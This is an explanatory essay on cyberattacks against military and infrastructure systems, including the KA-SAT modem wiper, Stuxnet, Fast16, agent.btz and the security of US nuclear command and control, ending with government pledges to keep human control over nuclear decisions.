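At 03:02 UTC on 24 February, engineers saw a flood of malicious traffic from modems inside Ukraine, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. They forced the offending modems offline, but others took their place. Meanwhile, the number of connected modems began to fall slowly. At about 04:15, large numbers started dropping off the network across much of Europe. Within 45 minutes tens of thousands had disconnected, and none tried to reconnect.

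The intruders had sent the modems a management command to run a destructive program. The modems executed it because it was an ordinary type of command and came from the usual source. A Viasat official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the attackers had used "the normal function of the management plane", the part of the network that controls the terminals.

Researchers have disputed whether the flood happened. Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University told Valentino in 2022 that there was no empirical evidence for it, since a modem that the program had wiped could not send anything. But the traffic could have come from modems that had not been wiped. Colaluca later said that the servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes. Santamarta accepted that there may have been a flood and suspected that the attackers meant it to distract Skylogic's engineers. If so, it succeeded,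 because the engineers had over an hour between the first alarm and the mass disconnection and did not find the intruders in time.

### The program that wiped the modems

Three weeks after the attack, somebody in Italy uploaded a small program called "ukrop" to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen, researchers at the security company SentinelOne, explained how it worked in *AcidRain*, the name they gave the program. If it has full privileges on the device, AcidRain first deletes files. It then searches for storage devices by trying up to a hundred numbered names for each type. It either erases each device it finds or overwrites up to 256 kilobytes of it with descending numbers. Finally, it restarts the modem, which no longer has the software it needs to work.

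Viasat had until then said only that "legitimate" commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen doubted that ordinary commands could do so much damage, and proposed that the intruders had used the management system to deliver AcidRain, with a legitimate command running the malicious program. The Record reported in *Viasat confirms report of wiper malware used in Ukraine cyberattack* that Viasat then agreed that their analysis was consistent with its own.

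In 2022 Viasat said it had no evidence that anyone had used or compromised its standard update processes, but in 2023 Colaluca described intruders on the server that delivered updates. Both statements can be true if the intruders used that server without following the usual procedure for new firmware.

Santamarta found that the modem had a way to do this. He obtained two modems, one wiped and one healthy, copied their memory and examined the software in the healthy one. His report, Reversemode's *VIASAT incident* (2022), explains that the modem could check the signature on new firmware but did so only if its settings required it. With the check switched off, the modem tested new firmware only for copying errors, and an attacker's file would pass that test. A separate management function could install and run any program, signed or not. Santamarta noted that this function matched the published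 facts well, but he does not claim that the intruders used it.

AcidRain's crude method suggests that its developers either knew little about the modem's firmware or wanted a tool they could reuse on other devices. Colaluca thought better basic security would probably have prevented the simpler part of the attack. Other parts, including later efforts to keep particular terminals offline, required a deep understanding of the network.

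### What Ukraine and Germany lost

In March 2022 the Ukrainian cybersecurity official Victor Zhora called the attack "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Journalists took him to mean that the army could not coordinate its defence. He later denied this in an interview for Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*. He said that the armed forces relied mainly on land lines, with satellite as a backup, and that they continued to coordinate after losing it.

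Critics replied that Zhora was retreating from his earlier statement, and that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front. Once Russia jammed their radios, those soldiers would have needed satellite links. But a person who had worked with the Ukrainian military said that it had too few Viasat terminals for their loss to matter much, and that mobile phones kept working. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack worsened front-line communications.

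Zhora had a reason to play down the damage, but the other evidence mostly supports him. Ukraine withstood the attack because it had other means of communication, and few of its weapons in 2022 needed a satellite link to work. A similar attack on Starlink would do far more harm now that pilots use it to control drones.

In Germany, about 5,800 Enercon wind turbines lost their connection. Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service. The turbines kept generating electricity because their onboard computers did not need outside instructions, but their operators could no longer monitor or adjust them remotely. This degraded mode is reassuring in a machine that is fairly safe to leave alone, but would be much less so in a weapon, where the ability to stop the machine matters more than keeping it running.

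### Replacing the modems

Viasat maintains that the attack did no permanent damage and that a factory reset would fully restore a modem, but many customers needed their modems replaced. Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said that restarting the modems did nothing and that "they had to go back to the factory to be swapped out". A modem can receive new software only if it is already running some. Santamarta found an emergency feature for broadcasting new firmware to modems by satellite, but the feature was part of the software in the modem's memory, so it presumably did not work on a modem that AcidRain had wiped.

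Some modems recovered with an update over the satellite link. For the rest, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors by 30 March. The company was in the United States, almost all the affected modems were in Europe, and often only the distributors could identify the customers who had them. Meanwhile, the attackers kept flooding the servers, so modems that dropped off the network could not get back on. According to CyberScoop, this went on for several weeks. Viasat eventually moved the service to new infrastructure.

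The intruders disabled the modems in one night, but shipping replacements took weeks. An armed force in the same position could recover faster if each device kept a copy of its original software that no remote command could overwrite.

### Why Russian units replace DJI's firmware

The Dutch have only talked about jailbreaking the F-35, but Russian volunteers have jailbroken large numbers of the much cheaper Mavic 3, a small camera drone made by the Chinese company DJI. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use the Mavic 3, but they buy it through third parties because DJI opposes military use of its drones and has stopped selling to either country.

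DJI's firmware causes problems in a war. It makes the drone broadcast an identification signal that special receivers can pick up, which could lead an enemy to it. It also keeps the drone out of zones that DJI has closed to flying and limits how high and how far it can fly. The drone relies on satellite navigation too, so false signals can give it the wrong position.

In July 2023 a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front released 1001, replacement firmware for DJI drones. According to Oleg Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, 1001 switches off the drone's identification signal, lifts DJI's limits, and lets the drone use larger batteries and fly without satellite navigation. Nobody can remove 1001 once it is installed, so an owner who finds a fault in it cannot return to DJI's software.

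The group does not publish the firmware. A soldier or supplier takes the drone to a service centre, where staff install 1001 from a terminal, a laptop that the group has set up. The terminals receive new versions from the group's servers. Shakirov thinks the group distributes the firmware this way to keep it from civilians and Ukrainians, though copies have reportedly leaked.

By August 2024 more than 400 centres offered the service. The group said then that it had modified over 90,000 drones, and by the end of May 2025 it claimed 250,000. DroneXL (2024) reports that Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, doubted the earlier figure. No outsider can check either figure. Shakirov finds them believable, because even 500 drones a day would mean only one or two per centre. Even a fraction of the claimed totals would make the group's servers important to the Russian war effort.

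### The attack of July 2025

In July 2025 the group announced that hackers had broken into its servers, put a false message on the terminals and shut the servers down. It told the service centres to stop using the terminals until further notice. The developers called the risk of malicious code in the firmware "extremely low", according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. They later said they had checked the versions installed in the week before the attack and found no changes.

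Nearly all of this comes from the victims, who had good reason to reassure their users. Because the victims admitted losing their servers, they may also have been honest about the firmware, but soldiers had to take their word for it. The hackers evidently reached the terminals, since they changed what appeared on the screens. It is unclear whether a terminal would have rejected a false version of 1001 if the hackers had sent one.

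Shakirov estimates that the shutdown could have delayed 500 to 560 drones a day, if the developers' figures are right. Other modified firmware exists, so Russian units had alternatives. Drones that already had the 1001 firmware presumably kept flying, because the servers supply the firmware and do not control the aircraft. Nobody claimed the attack at the time, but Shakirov thinks Ukrainian military intelligence is a reasonable guess for who carried it out.

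Ukrainian intelligence had claimed a similar operation in February 2024, against servers that Russian forces used to modify the controllers of DJI drones. According to Kyiv Post, it said that the Russians had lost access to their drones and probably could not steer them by remote control. Shakirov said only that users could not update their controllers during the attack. His account is easier to believe, since a controller does not normally need its update server to fly a drone. The larger claim would be true only if Russian pilots had made every flight depend on a live connection to the servers.

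Intruders can also interfere with firmware before it reaches a customer's computer. On 24 July 2026 someone took over the internet address settings of CubePilot, an Australian company whose autopilots steer many kinds of drones. CubePilot supplies guidance systems to Ukraine, according to Cyber Daily's *Aussie unmanned systems firm CubePilot boss warns of ‘security incident’* (2026). The takeover let the attacker send visitors to a false site and obtain certificates that would make browsers accept it as genuine. The company regained control the same day. It told customers not to install firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it had finished its checks, according to SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026).

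### Two genuine updates that did harm

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that organisations use to manage their own networks. In early 2020 intruders planted a hidden program on the computer that built Orion. During each build, the hidden program replaced one source code file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result with its real key and sent it out as a routine update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The back door waited up to two weeks before contacting the intruders, who then chose a much smaller number of victims to break into, including nine US federal agencies by the White House's count. The security company FireEye discovered the back door in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

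In July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers by mistake, with no intruder involved. Its Falcon program runs deep inside the Windows operating system to watch for attacks. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a small data file to help Falcon recognise new threats. The file called for one more item of data than Falcon's code supplied, so Falcon read past the end of its memory and crashed Windows. A fault in CrowdStrike's automatic checker had let the file through. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft. Technicians had to delete the file by hand from many of them. Some customers had deliberately kept Falcon on an older version, but their computers crashed too because that setting did not cover data files.

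### What a signature proves

The KA-SAT attack would have been much harder if the modems had run only programs signed with a key that Viasat kept off the management network, because the intruders would have had to steal that key too. A strict signature check could also protect a CubePilot customer who downloaded a fake file, since the attacker had taken the company's web address but, as far as anyone knows, not its signing key.

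Signature checks did not protect SolarWinds' customers, because the company had unknowingly signed an intruder's code. Customers' computers correctly accepted the signature as real, but it proved only that the file came from SolarWinds, not that it was safe. A company can just as easily sign code that contains its own mistakes.

These two dangers need different remedies. Engineers can build the same source code on two separate computers and compare the results, which would probably have exposed the swapped file at SolarWinds. CrowdStrike's error was in the original, so both copies would have matched. Testing the file on real machines or releasing it to a few customers first would very likely have caught the error. An armed force that treats mission data as harmless because it is "only data" could repeat the mistake of customers who pinned Falcon's code but not its data files.

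Attackers can send a device harmful commands as well as harmful files. Falco argued that Viasat should have verified every command, even one from inside its own network. Melody Champlin of the security company IronNet warned Valentino that each extra control makes a network harder to use, and engineers trying to keep a service running may resent the delay. But the inconvenience would be small if a second person had to approve only commands sent to thousands of devices at once.

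Signatures also usually remain valid after someone finds a flaw in the software. An intruder who controls a management server could send a device an old version that the maker signed, then exploit a flaw that later versions fixed. The device can prevent this by refusing any version older than the one it runs, but its owner then cannot roll back a bad update.

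## Agent.btz, Stuxnet and the crossing of air gaps

The intruders who wiped KA-SAT's modems reached them over a network. An armed force can try to shut out such intruders with an air gap, which keeps its computers disconnected from outside networks, but its staff still have to carry data across the gap by hand. In 2008 a simple worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, got into classified US military networks on a flash drive. Around the same time, sabotage software called Stuxnet got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, and interfered with the machinery while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

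### Why isolated systems still exchange data

Even an isolated weapon needs new maps, mission data and software repairs, and its maintenance records have to go out so that somebody can order parts. Technicians carry this data on discs, removable drives, laptops or a portable loader like the Chinook's.

Factories have the same problem. Industrial controllers, small computers without a screen or keyboard, operate a plant's valves and motors. Engineers write a controller's program on an ordinary Windows computer, often a laptop, and then connect that computer to the controller. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a technical study by the security company Symantec, notes that most of these Windows computers are not on a network, so an infection would probably reach them on a removable drive.

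Many of the people who bring in the laptops work for outside contractors. Langner (2013) argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that almost every industrial or military site with such controllers relies on contractors, and that many of them are good engineers with poor computer security. An attacker who cannot get past a site's own defences can infect a contractor's laptop and wait for its owner to take it inside.

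### The worm on classified US networks

The American infection began when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm, known as agent.btz, spread into a network run by US Central Command, according to Threatpost. It then reached classified systems. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary who disclosed the incident in 2010, said someone had used a flash drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Until then, he said in remarks reported by CHDS, the Pentagon "did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

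Agent.btz was a variant of an older worm. It copied itself from a drive to a computer, and from the computer to other drives. A Windows feature called autorun made this easier by starting a program on a drive as soon as someone plugged the drive in.

The worm also tried to download a further program, which it could not have done from a computer with no route to the internet. But MITRE ATT&CK's *Agent.btz* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, reports that the worm also wrote a file to every flash drive plugged into an infected computer, with details of the computer and a log of activity. If somebody later put that drive into a machine with internet access, the information could presumably have travelled on from there.

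It is not clear whether any secrets got out this way. According to the Associated Press (2010), Lynn wrote that the worm had set up a "digital beachhead" from which data could be sent to servers under foreign control. Threatpost wrote that data was sent, which goes further than Lynn's wording.

The clean-up, which the Pentagon called Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months, according to the security company Netsurion. It probably took so long partly because a single forgotten drive could reinfect a cleaned computer. The Pentagon banned all removable drives from November 2008 until February 2010. The ban closed the worm's route but also a normal way of moving data, which may be why the Pentagon lifted it.

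Commanders also sped up the installation of software that looks for threats on each computer and got a better idea of what was connected to their networks. According to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, the episode hastened the creation of US Cyber Command, but some insiders doubted Lynn's statement that a foreign intelligence agency was responsible. Lynn conceded that the worm was unsophisticated. "It isn't the most capable threat, but that's the point," he told reporters, according to Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010). He was right to worry more about how the worm got in than about what it could do, since a more capable program could have used the same drive.

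### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall tubes in which a rotor spins uranium gas about 63,000 times a minute. Iran used an old, fragile design called the IR-1 and linked the machines in groups of 164, called cascades.

According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), the United States and Israel created Stuxnet to slow this work, and a Dutch mole secretly installed it in Iran in autumn 2007. The oldest known version could spread only in project files for Siemens controllers, so an engineer had to open an infected file. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues explain in *Stuxnet 0.5* that this version infected any such files on a removable drive plugged into an infected computer.

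The 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet spread far more aggressively, over local networks and on USB sticks. Some carried drivers signed with stolen certificates, so Windows accepted them as genuine. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost direct access to people who worked on the plant's controllers and needed the software to reach the controllers by itself.

Symantec traced about 12,000 Stuxnet infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Langner thinks contractors then unknowingly carried the worm into Natanz on their laptops and USB sticks. They also took it to their other clients, and by September 2010 it was on about 100,000 computers around the world.

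Almost none of those computers controlled anything that Stuxnet was designed to damage. The later versions looked for a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters from either a Finnish or an Iranian manufacturer. Frequency converters set the speed of motors. The older version read the labels engineers had given to valves and sensors, and continued only if the labels matched the numbering of the halls and cascades at Natanz.

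### Changing the speed of the centrifuges

Once it had found its target, the later version monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm they were running at the expected speed. It then commanded a speed of 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes and let the motors return to normal. About 27 days later it commanded them down to 120 revolutions a minute and back up again, which took 50 minutes. After another 27 days the cycle started again.

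The higher speed is close to the maximum an IR-1 rotor can withstand. Slowing down is also dangerous, because the rotor passes through certain speeds at which it vibrates and may break. The motors probably did not have time to reach either extreme, but some rotors could fail without reaching them.

Stuxnet controlled the Siemens equipment through functions that the manufacturer had provided for engineers. Langner stresses that it needed no software flaw to do this. The KA-SAT intruders similarly used an ordinary management command. A manufacturer cannot simply patch such a function, because customers depend on it.

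### What the operators saw

Langner, who analysed Stuxnet's code, says the older version, which attacked the plant's valves, was the one that played back recordings of normal readings. Popular accounts often say the recordings played while the centrifuges sped up and slowed down, which he says is wrong.

IR-1 centrifuges broke so often that Iran had built a protection system to keep the others running when one failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, the system closed the valves around it, and other valves released any excess gas. Stuxnet took over this system's controllers, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop. Then it closed the valves on most of the centrifuges but left the gas supply open, so the pressure rose. McDonald and colleagues calculate that the attack allowed for five times the normal pressure, at which the gas could turn solid.

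The control room screens would have shown normal pressure throughout the attack. The automatic alarms relied on the same readings, so they would not have gone off. The plant's own control program kept running, but on false data, and its commands no longer reached the valves. An operator who became suspicious and tried to open a valve through the system would not have been able to until the attack ended.

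The later attack on the motors was hidden more crudely. It suspended the controller's normal program, which also updated the speed readings, so any screen that showed them would have stayed at the last normal value. Nobody would have found this odd, because the speed hardly ever changes. Stuxnet also hid the added code from engineers who inspected the controller's program from an infected computer. Langner points out that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection.

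### How much damage it did

Stuxnet is usually estimated to have disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, based this estimate on UN nuclear inspectors' reports, which showed that Iran had replaced roughly that number in late 2009 or early 2010. At its peak the plant had 8,692 centrifuges. Officials close to the inspectors said that as many as a tenth could fail in an ordinary year, so Iran lost roughly as many in a few months as it might normally lose in a year.

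Faulty parts might also explain the losses. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the frequency converters that Stuxnet looked for, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months of the losses. But Stuxnet's code contains the IR-1's exact design frequency, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

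Stuxnet probably broke many of the 1,000 centrifuges. Its effect on the nuclear programme is harder to judge. Langner estimated that it caused a two-year delay but acknowledged that nobody knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected. He thinks the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually, because a sudden mass failure would have prompted an investigation and Iran had thousands of spares.

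### Fast16 and the false simulations

In April 2026 researchers working with the security company SentinelOne described another sabotage program, Fast16. One of them was Guerrero-Saade, who had also analysed the program that wiped the KA-SAT modems. The Hacker News (2026) presented Fast16 as years older than Stuxnet, but Zero Day argues that the two were developed at the same time. The surviving copy of Fast16 was compiled in August 2005, and Stuxnet's makers registered internet addresses for its control servers that November.

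According to Symantec's *Fast16*, published in May 2026, Fast16 altered the results of two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate explosions and crashes. It did not touch any machinery. It made the programs report pressures that were too low, but only once the density of the material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre in a simulation involving high explosives. Uranium, which normally has a density of about 19, gets that dense only when the explosives in a nuclear bomb compress it.

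Zero Day reports that the aim was to persuade engineers that a workable design had failed. Symantec is less certain whether the false results made a design look worse or better than it was. Nobody has established whether the results fooled anyone. David Albright, who also wrote the Natanz estimate, is confident that the target was Iran, though he does not completely rule out North Korea or Syria.

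Fast16 would have defeated two precautions. Engineers who doubted a result might have repeated the simulation on another computer, but Fast16 spread through the local network, so the second computer would have produced the same wrong result. They might also have gone back to an earlier version of the simulation software. Symantec found that Fast16's makers added support for an older version after a newer one, which suggests that the engineers did go back and the attackers adapted. If so, the rollback failed because the fault lay outside the simulation software.

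### An attacker who cannot steer

The makers of Stuxnet knew that they would lose contact with their software. McDonald and colleagues write that the attackers designed it to work on its own for that reason, and Symantec found that the program contained everything needed for the sabotage. The attackers could still update it, but somebody had to carry a new copy into the plant, where infected computers would pass it to each other.

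Stuxnet's independence had drawbacks for the attackers. According to Langner, they could not have stopped the attack on controllers that were already infected. After Iran blocked the connection to their servers in August 2010, they could not monitor the software's spread either. They also had to guess how the plant would be configured when the software arrived. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade, which would have made the attack on the valves useless.

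Spies have since found ways to communicate with air-gapped computers, but only slowly. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) reports that GoldenJackal repeatedly used tools for crossing air gaps against a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. The group had attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Advanced Threat Group GoldenJackal Exploits Air-Gapped Systems*, one tool in the embassy attack moved malicious files on USB drives, and another collected documents and sent them out.

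*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean group's tool that uses removable drives to carry commands to isolated computers and bring data back. But a command arrives only when an unsuspecting employee carries a drive across the air gap, and the attacker learns the result only when a drive comes back.

An air gap is therefore a much better defence against an attacker who needs to control a weapon than against one who only wants to disable it. A saboteur can decide months ahead that a missile should fail after a certain date or near a certain place. An attacker who wanted to use the missile would have to choose targets as the fighting developed, which is hardly possible by flash drive. One-way transfer devices that let data in but not out would stop the theft of documents but not a prepared attack.

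### Losing control without knowing it

The operators at Natanz kept their full authority but saw no reason to use it, as did the Syrian radar crews in 2007, if the common account of that raid is correct. Operators in this position need information that does not pass through the compromised computers. At Natanz, a pressure gauge wired separately from the controllers would have revealed the attack on the valves, and the sound of the rotors might have revealed the attack on the motors. A second screen connected to the same controller would not have helped. The crew of a ship or an aircraft can sometimes look outside, but the pilot of a distant drone has only the information sent over the link.

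False readings can keep doing harm after someone discovers them. Zero Day reports that once Stuxnet became public, Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment and began to suspect sabotage when something went wrong. A commander who has once been deceived by false readings may likewise hesitate to act on a true warning.

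## Isolation in nuclear command and control

The United States keeps its nuclear weapons further from outside networks than its other forces, and their record is the best evidence that isolation can work. But the barriers protect the launch of a weapon much better than they protect the warning that might prompt one. A US president warned of incoming nuclear missiles would have three to six minutes to decide what to do, according to *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, a Gulf News essay by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a Princeton researcher. Iran's engineers, by contrast, had months to work out why centrifuges were failing at Natanz.

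### From warning to launch

The armed forces call the whole apparatus nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

Satellites usually detect an attack first, from the heat of the missiles' engines. Software then calculates where each missile came from and where it will land. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force*, reports that the satellites record about 8,000 bursts of heat a year, only about 200 of them from missile launches. Radars detect the missiles later in their flight. The warning system uses both kinds of sensor because they rely on different physics, so a single fault is unlikely to produce false readings in both.

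The president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, then confers remotely with military leaders. Officers send any launch order to bombers, submarines and the centres that control missiles in silos, using several telephone, satellite and radio networks in case some fail.

Two officers staff each underground launch centre, which normally controls ten of the 400 land-based Minuteman missiles. They compare the codes in the message with sealed codes from a safe. If the codes match, they unlock the missiles, select the targets and turn their launch keys together. A second centre monitors the commands that the first one sends.

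### Locks, codes and second sources

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until somebody enters a code that its crew do not normally hold. It guards against thieves and rogue crews only if the code stays secret. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) reports that Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, was sure he had arranged for these locks to be installed on Minuteman missiles. But Blair (2015) maintains that until 1977 the unlock code was eight zeroes and that the crews knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman, but Blair is a strong witness because he served as a launch officer in Montana from 1972 to 1974. If he is right, the locks gave no protection against the crews for years, and McNamara still did not know this in 2004.

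The rule that two officers must act together protects against one who is mistaken or malicious. A remote intruder would need the president's authorisation code, which reportedly exists only in physical form and so would not be on any computer in a communications network they took over. The codes have to stay secret because, as Blair writes, a missile fires when it receives a short stream of computer code, whatever the source. Like a valid signature on a software update, the right code proves only that the sender has the secret.

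Blair, citing unnamed military officials, reports that the Pentagon discovered in the mid-1990s that outside hackers could have taken control of a radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. He says the Navy then added a further check, requiring crews to reject an unexpected order unless a second source confirmed it. This was a sensible remedy because it would still work if hackers found another way into the transmitter.

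### What the floppy disks protected

Some of the isolation was accidental. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries orders and targeting information to Air Force units, became fully operational in 1968, long before most military computers had any link to a public network. Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye* reports that the system used eight-inch floppy disks until June 2019, when the Air Force replaced them with solid-state storage. By then, its core computer, an IBM Series/1, had run in the same place for more than 40 years, according to Oakes's *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*.

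Floppy disks made an attack harder, although nobody chose them for security. They had little room for an elaborate program, and a malicious file was easier to spot among the few files on a disk. Computers also did not run programs from floppy disks automatically, whereas Windows did so from the flash drives that spread agent.btz.

Floppy disks can carry malware, although some generals said that nobody could hack them. Borja points out that criminals distributed the first ransomware on floppies in 1989. Old systems may also have lost their isolation. Pentagon testers examined decades-old military networks that were supposedly safe and found later additions that were missing from the security plans and could have let an attacker in.

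GAO put the upkeep of the old command system at about $75 million a year in 2016, largely because spare parts were obsolete and hard to find, according to VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*. Missile repairs are slow to arrange. If a missile has an important target, planners have to assign that target to another missile before technicians can start work, and they usually need about 45 days' notice. Known flaws can therefore go unfixed for much longer than they would in an office computer.

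Newer equipment soon has the same problem. Britain's Royal Navy put a customised version of Windows XP on its missile submarines in about 2008, and Microsoft stopped issuing security updates for XP in 2014. Navies keep submarines for far longer than Microsoft supports a version of Windows. The British submarines reportedly have special safeguards.

### The loss of contact with 50 missiles

In the early hours of 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 missiles of one squadron. VICE News, which reviewed internal Air Force records, traces the failure to a circuit card that a maintenance worker had installed about ten hours earlier. The card had slipped a sixteenth of an inch out of its slot, either from vibration or because the worker had not pushed it in properly.

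The squadron's five launch centres take turns querying the missiles about their condition. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that after the card came loose, one centre began transmitting in the wrong time slot. This jammed the channel for all five. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, an Air Force spokesman, compared it to 50 people trying to speak at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

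For about 45 minutes the crews could not check the condition of their missiles. Blair says they could not have launched them on the president's orders, or known whether someone else was trying to launch them. They had also lost the ability to stop an unauthorised launch. Security cameras showed that the missiles were still in their silos, but guards needed several hours to inspect every site. The crews restored contact by moving control of all 50 missiles to one launch centre, then reconnected the other centres, except for one that stayed offline for investigation.

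An aircraft could still have sent the missiles a launch order by radio, using a system the Air Force has in case an enemy destroys the centres on the ground. Thomas could therefore say that the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected", even though the crews on the ground could not use them.

This backup also created a risk. Borja explains that the ground centres normally send a continuous signal that stops the missiles from accepting airborne commands, and the outage interrupted that signal. If someone had imitated the airborne launch command, the crews could not have stopped the missiles. The danger was probably small, because the impostor would have needed the right codes as well as a transmitter. The designers had clearly decided that a missile cut off from its crew should remain ready to launch, so an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by destroying the launch centres. The same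 design means that a loose card can leave the missiles open to radio commands that their crews cannot block.

John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, called the incident "a big deal, no matter what the Administration says", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer*. In 300 shifts, he had seen crews lose contact with a single missile three or four times.

Circuit cards had caused two similar failures in 1998, and investigators had recommended changes to how technicians installed the cards. According to the official report on the 2010 outage, the Air Force had never made some of these changes, which might have prevented or shortened the failure. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on new software, equipment to detect this kind of jamming, and hardware to keep the cards in place.

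President Obama ordered a wider investigation into whether hackers could exploit similar weaknesses. The government classified the resulting report, known as Red Domino, and accounts of it conflict. Blair writes that the silos had internet connections through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, and that repairs would have taken days or weeks. Robert Morris, who co-wrote the report, told VICE News that "we really didn't find anything". Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if Blair is right, the flaw would have let hackers disable the missiles, which is much easier than launching them.

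### What modernisation changes

The United States is replacing the missiles, the bombers and much of the command network at the same time, as Gebara (2026) explained in Air Force testimony to Congress. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that maintaining and modernising NC3 alone would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

The new land-based missile, Sentinel, depends heavily on software that is behind schedule. ExchangeMonitor's *Sentinel software development “slower than anticipated,” GAO says* (2026) reports that program officials doubt whether the contractor, Northrop Grumman, can finish it on time. As of February 2026, the Air Force and the contractor had not settled the software's design or delivery schedule, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). The Air Force is restructuring the program after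 large cost overruns, which at least gives it a chance to correct the design before the missile enters service. Borja cites research showing that most errors in such systems arise during design and cost more to fix the longer they go unnoticed.

The Air Force has to keep Minuteman working until Sentinel is ready, and GAO reported in September 2025 that it will have to operate both systems during the changeover. Officials were considering whether some Minuteman missiles could serve until 2050, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force urged to strengthen Sentinel ICBM transition planning*. Security teams will therefore have to protect two generations of equipment and be careful about any connection between them, because hackers can use a new device to reach an older network that was never designed to keep them out.

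It is unclear how far the Pentagon will connect the new systems to other networks. In 2016 the chair of the Air Force's scientific advisory board said that future nuclear systems would be "network-connected". A Pentagon report the following year advised against networking them "by default". Andrew Futter, a nuclear security specialist at the University of Leicester, has warned that staff may not understand the new computers well enough to recognise false reports the way people did in the past.

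Nuclear and conventional forces share important equipment. Both use the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which are hardened against attack, and some missile-warning radars also serve missile defence. In a conventional war, an enemy might attack a satellite to disrupt ordinary operations and also damage a nuclear link. Pentagon officials say an attack on nuclear command, control and communications would be highly escalatory. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.3 billion for replacement communications satellites and $3.5 billion for missile-warning satellites, and counted on another $9.4 billion for the missile-warning satellites from a separate spending law.

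More of the parts in NC3 will come from commercial suppliers. These parts are cheaper and often work better, but they may need regular updates, so the supplier's update channel becomes a possible way into NC3. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the programs for the warning satellites and for a new satellite terminal had not followed some procedures for guarding against sabotage by suppliers. When testers sent nuclear emergency messages through the terminal in 2015, some never arrived and others arrived corrupted.

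The future of the airborne launch system is also unsettled. It now flies on the Navy's E-6B, which also relays orders to submarines. The Navy's replacement aircraft will do only the relay work. In December 2025 the Air Force announced a meeting with industry about another aircraft for the E-6B's other work, and Congress has withheld some money until it receives a plan. The Air Force still has time, because the Navy intends to keep the E-6B until fiscal 2038.

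### What governments have promised about AI

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said in a UN working paper that they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warnings and assessments that reach a president. A US policy review that year made a similar commitment and applied it to ending nuclear use as well as starting it. But the wording does not say how much a person must do, so an officer who reads out a computer's assessment without checking it is arguably "involved".

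Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the working paper also does not mention AI. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the project behind Maven, adds that the State Department drafted similar language for an international declaration on military AI but left it out of the final version.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping addressed AI directly in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their affirmation added China's support, but it is not legally binding, and it covers less than the 2022 statements because a government could let AI identify incoming missiles or route launch orders and still say that a human had made the decision.

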